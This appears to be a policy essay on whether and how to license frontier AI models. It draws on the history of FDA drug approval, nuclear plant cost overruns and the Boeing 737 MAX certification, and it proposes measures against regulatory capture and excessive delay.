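Nobody can recall a model's weights after they are published, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. A sensible test would compare the model with what people can already download. If it adds little to their ability to do harm, refusing permission to publish the weights would do little to protect anyone. If it adds a lot, the regulator could let the developer sell access through its own servers and hold back the weights, perhaps until software companies had fixed the flaws the model could exploit.

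Open-weight developers would lose some business even under this test, and it would bind only companies the regulator has authority over. If the United States delayed American open-weight models while Chinese developers kept publishing theirs, American users could switch to the Chinese ones. The safety benefit would then last only until a foreign model matched the delayed ones.

### Blame for accidents but not for delay

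The other main objection is that a regulator would refuse or delay too much. Families and the press know whom to blame when it approves a product that kills people, but people who die because it held up a product may never find out that the product would have saved them. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1970s. Schmidt said the agency had given up counting the congressional hearings that criticized it for approving a drug, but couldn't find one in its history about a failure to approve a drug.

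A simple example shows how this could distort a decision about AI. Suppose three more months of testing would cut the chance that a model causes a $50 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving is

0.005 × $50 billion = $250 million.

If delaying a model for tests would cost its users $1 billion, the regulator should let the company release it. But an official who expects blame only for accidents would order the tests.

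If the accident could cost $500 billion, however, the expected saving is $2.5 billion and the official is right to wait. Whether a regulator is too cautious therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst outcomes could be, which nobody can estimate well for frontier AI. The harm from delay is also uncertain. It may be small if users already have a model that is nearly as good, and large if hospitals need the new one to find flaws in their software before attackers do.

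### What the 1962 drug law did

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation cite the FDA. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* argues against copying it, while *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval system for frontier AI, calls the FDA's record a success.

From 1938, American companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. If the FDA didn't reject the drug within 60 days, the company could sell it. Thalidomide, a sedative, later caused severe birth defects in many countries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market, but companies had handed out more than 2.5 million tablets in the United States as an experimental drug. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. It also gave the FDA control over human trials and ended automatic approval.

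The number of new drugs fell sharply. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives an average of 50 innovative drugs a year in the late 1950s and 17 a year in the late 1960s. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the most influential attempt to estimate how much of the drop the law caused. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how the number of new drugs responded to demand for medicine, then predicted how many would have appeared after 1962 under the old rules. He attributed the whole gap between the predicted and actual numbers to the law.

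Peltzman also estimated the law's costs and benefits to consumers. As Seidman summarizes them, people saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs. They lost $300–400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because companies faced less competition. The net loss was therefore between

$300 million + $50 million − $100 million = $250 million

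and $350 million a year. Peltzman's estimates for safety were much more speculative, because he had to guess how many disasters the law had prevented and put a value on deaths and disease.

The FDA replied that the decline had started before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman's model already allowed for an earlier decline, and he answered that the FDA's judgments of importance were subjective. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas made the more damaging criticism that Peltzman had looked only at demand, so the shortfall he found could include the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. For instance, researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever Congress did.

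Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to separate these causes. British companies faced the same scientific problems and had lived through thalidomide, but Britain didn't require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If the British decline is what would have happened anyway, the extra American decline is

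5.9 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 2.1.

Using more detailed models, they estimated that the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. This is probably an underestimate, because Britain also tightened its rules somewhat and British companies had to meet American rules to sell in the United States. But they had British figures for only two years before the change, and they measured only development costs, not whether patients were better off.

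Seidman also describes a study by the pharmacologist William Wardell, who compared the drugs that patients could get in the United States and Britain. Wardell concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being more cautious than Britain. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs from 1968 to 1972, which staff blamed on one official who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. The agency then sped up its process, and by 1974 Wardell acknowledged a marked improvement.

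Some evidence also supports the claim that strict rules favor large companies. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon found that drug innovation had become more concentrated in large multinationals. More recently, in *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), Mulligan studied a 2017 law that lowered barriers to making generic drugs. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Mulligan calculated that easier copying would discourage some innovation, but that the gains from competition were larger.

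### Would an AI regulator repeat it?

The 1962 drug law is a worse guide to AI licensing than critics suggest, because American drugs already needed a safety review before it passed. Peltzman measured the effect of adding proof of effectiveness and other controls. A frontier AI regulator wouldn't need to check that a model writes good software, since customers can judge that for themselves.

Britain offers a closer comparison, because in 1963 it introduced safety reviews of drugs before their sale. Grabowski and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on the productivity of British drug research. This is mildly reassuring, but they had only eleven years of data and one of their estimates was a fall of about 30%, so they could have missed a substantial effect.

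Slow approval would be a bigger problem for AI than for drugs. The FDA's average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. At METR's latest doubling rate, AI models' time horizons would grow almost fourfold during a 7-month review and about 180-fold during a 27-month one. The approved model would be outdated by the time it was released. An AI regulator would have to decide within weeks, and reviewing every update separately would be impractical for products that change monthly.

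In a 2024 paper on approval regulation for frontier AI, Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued that simply copying the FDA would be a mistake, for several reasons. A pill has a fixed recipe, but an AI product is hard to define because customers can retrain the model or connect it to other software. Drug trials measure known kinds of harm, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms from AI. Those harms may also spread far beyond the person using the product, and many companies may have contributed to them. Carpenter and Ezell didn't rule out approval regulation, which they thought might become workable later if governments learned from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

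AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws a more favorable lesson. Drug companies have a strong reason to produce good evidence because they can't sell a drug without it, whereas rich technology companies can treat fines as a routine expense. This is the best argument for making release depend on approval, but it depends on the regulator knowing what good evidence looks like. Drug regulators can ask for a controlled trial, but AI regulators have no equally trusted test for deception, so a company might spend a great deal on evidence that proves little.

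### Nuclear power

Critics of Khanna's proposal for a commission like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could point to the cost of American reactors. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied 107 plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. For three of the four most common designs, the first plant cost less than any later plant that repeated the design.

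Indirect costs, such as engineering services and supervision, accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. That increase reflects poor management as well as regulation. To separate the two, the researchers modeled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material from escaping. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction, and about another 30% to research and redesign, which had several aims, including safety. Most of the rest came from problems such as low morale and badly organized work.

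These percentages depend on the researchers' judgment about what caused each change. For example, a building crew might have slowed down because of an inspection, a shortage of tools or both. The containment building also made up only 3–4% of a plant's total cost in the years for which they had full figures.

Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compared a typical American plant of 1987 with a well-run one. The typical plant cost $1.31 billion more, including interest, and took 26 months longer. Their model blamed the regulator for 22.2% of the extra cost and 13.0% of the delay:

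0.222 × $1.31 billion ≈ $290 million, and 0.13 × 26 ≈ 3.4 months.

The companies that designed and managed the plant caused more of both. The model attributes all the rework due to incomplete designs to the regulator, which may overstate the regulator's share. The comparison also leaves out much of what critics complain about, because the well-run plant had to follow safety rules too. The study therefore can't show how much cheaper a plant would have been without those rules.

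The clearest lesson for AI is about when new rules take effect. The NRC sometimes changed its requirements while companies were building, which forced them to tear out finished work. Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* says delays and overruns were especially large in those cases, though it also accepts that some new rules responded to real accidents, such as a 1975 fire at a plant in Alabama. An AI regulator could avoid much of this waste by applying most new rules only to training runs that haven't started, and reserving emergency orders for serious dangers discovered during a run. Software is also easier to change than concrete, though repeating a long training run could still cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

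Neither study compared these costs with the accidents that regulation may have prevented. Both examined plants that companies built, so they provide little evidence about plants that companies never started because approval looked too difficult. Critics who warn that a regulator would be too cautious worry most about this kind of loss.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers, but it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new flight software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

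Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee investigated the 737 MAX crashes for 18 months, obtaining about 600,000 pages of records and interviewing two dozen people. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed bad engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture. FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

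Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. CBS News reported that if the FAA had treated MCAS as a new function, the agency might have required simulator training for pilots, which would have cost Boeing up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. The investigators were also concerned that Boeing put undue pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA. Business Jet Traveler described cases in which these employees knew of safety concerns but didn't tell the agency.

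The report has limits as evidence. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. It also examined a single disaster, so it can't show how often delegated checks work well. Flying had become much safer over the previous two decades, while the FAA was delegating heavily.

Even so, the Boeing case is a serious warning for AI, because a new regulator would know less than the developers and would be tempted to rely on their staff. Capture made the rules too lenient, but it did not protect Boeing from its main rival, Airbus, and competition was one reason Boeing hurried. A captured AI regulator might likewise approve a large developer's dangerous model without keeping competitors out.

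Aviation regulators could ground the planes after the second crash, but no one could withdraw a model whose weights were already public, so a careless approval could do more lasting damage. An AI law should therefore ensure that the people who check a model don't depend on its developer for their jobs and can report directly to the regulator. The November version of the FRONTIER Act partly does this by having the government assign evaluators.

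### Rules that would limit the harm

Legislators can reduce the burden on small companies by making duties depend on size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would go further and regulate large developers as companies, rather than particular models. A start-up would then have no duties until it became large, and a large developer wouldn't need to work out which of its monthly updates counted as a new model. The FRONTIER Act's tiers combine the two approaches.

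A small company that is exempt from the rules can still build something dangerous, especially as training gets cheaper. A regulator could exempt small developers from paperwork such as annual audits but still require a short, government-funded test for the most serious dangers. It could also borrow from drug law, which lets a company that makes a generic drug rely on evidence from the original one. A start-up that adapts an approved model could similarly rely on the first developer's safety assessment, but it would still need to check what it had changed, since further training can remove a model's safeguards.

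A levy on the industry could pay for the regulator without hurting small firms if each company paid in proportion to its revenue. If six developers had to raise $30 million a year, equal shares would be $5 million each, but a company with 1% of the group's revenue would pay only $300,000 under a proportional levy.

However, levies can make a regulator depend on the companies it oversees. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA in return for targets on review times, and reviews have become much faster. But Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. An AI law could set deadlines and let the regulator extend them once for a stated reason, such as an alarming test result. Automatic approval after 60 days, as in the 1938 drug law, would be too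 risky for a model whose developer planned to publish its weights.

Conflict-of-interest rules could bar officials from owning shares in AI companies and make them wait a year or two after leaving the regulator before joining one. Strict rules would discourage some of the experts the regulator most needs, so it would have to offer better pay or accept having fewer applicants. It could apply the longest waiting periods to the few people who decide on licenses.

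Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for each approval, refusal and long delay would help with both capture and excessive caution. A start-up could see whether it had faced a harder test than a large rival. Congress could also require an annual estimate of the losses caused by delays, and hold hearings on the worst delays. Such hearings, which Schmidt said were missing, would give officials a reason to avoid excessive delay.

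Rejecting a regulator wouldn't necessarily avoid delays, because the White House is already causing them. The Cato Institute complained in July 2026 that the government had held up models from Anthropic and OpenAI under obscure standards, and that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". It thought the informal process had most of the faults of an FDA for AI and might worsen some of them. Cato was arguing against government vetting in general, but if vetting will happen anyway, its complaint is also a good argument for published standards, a deadline and a right of appeal.
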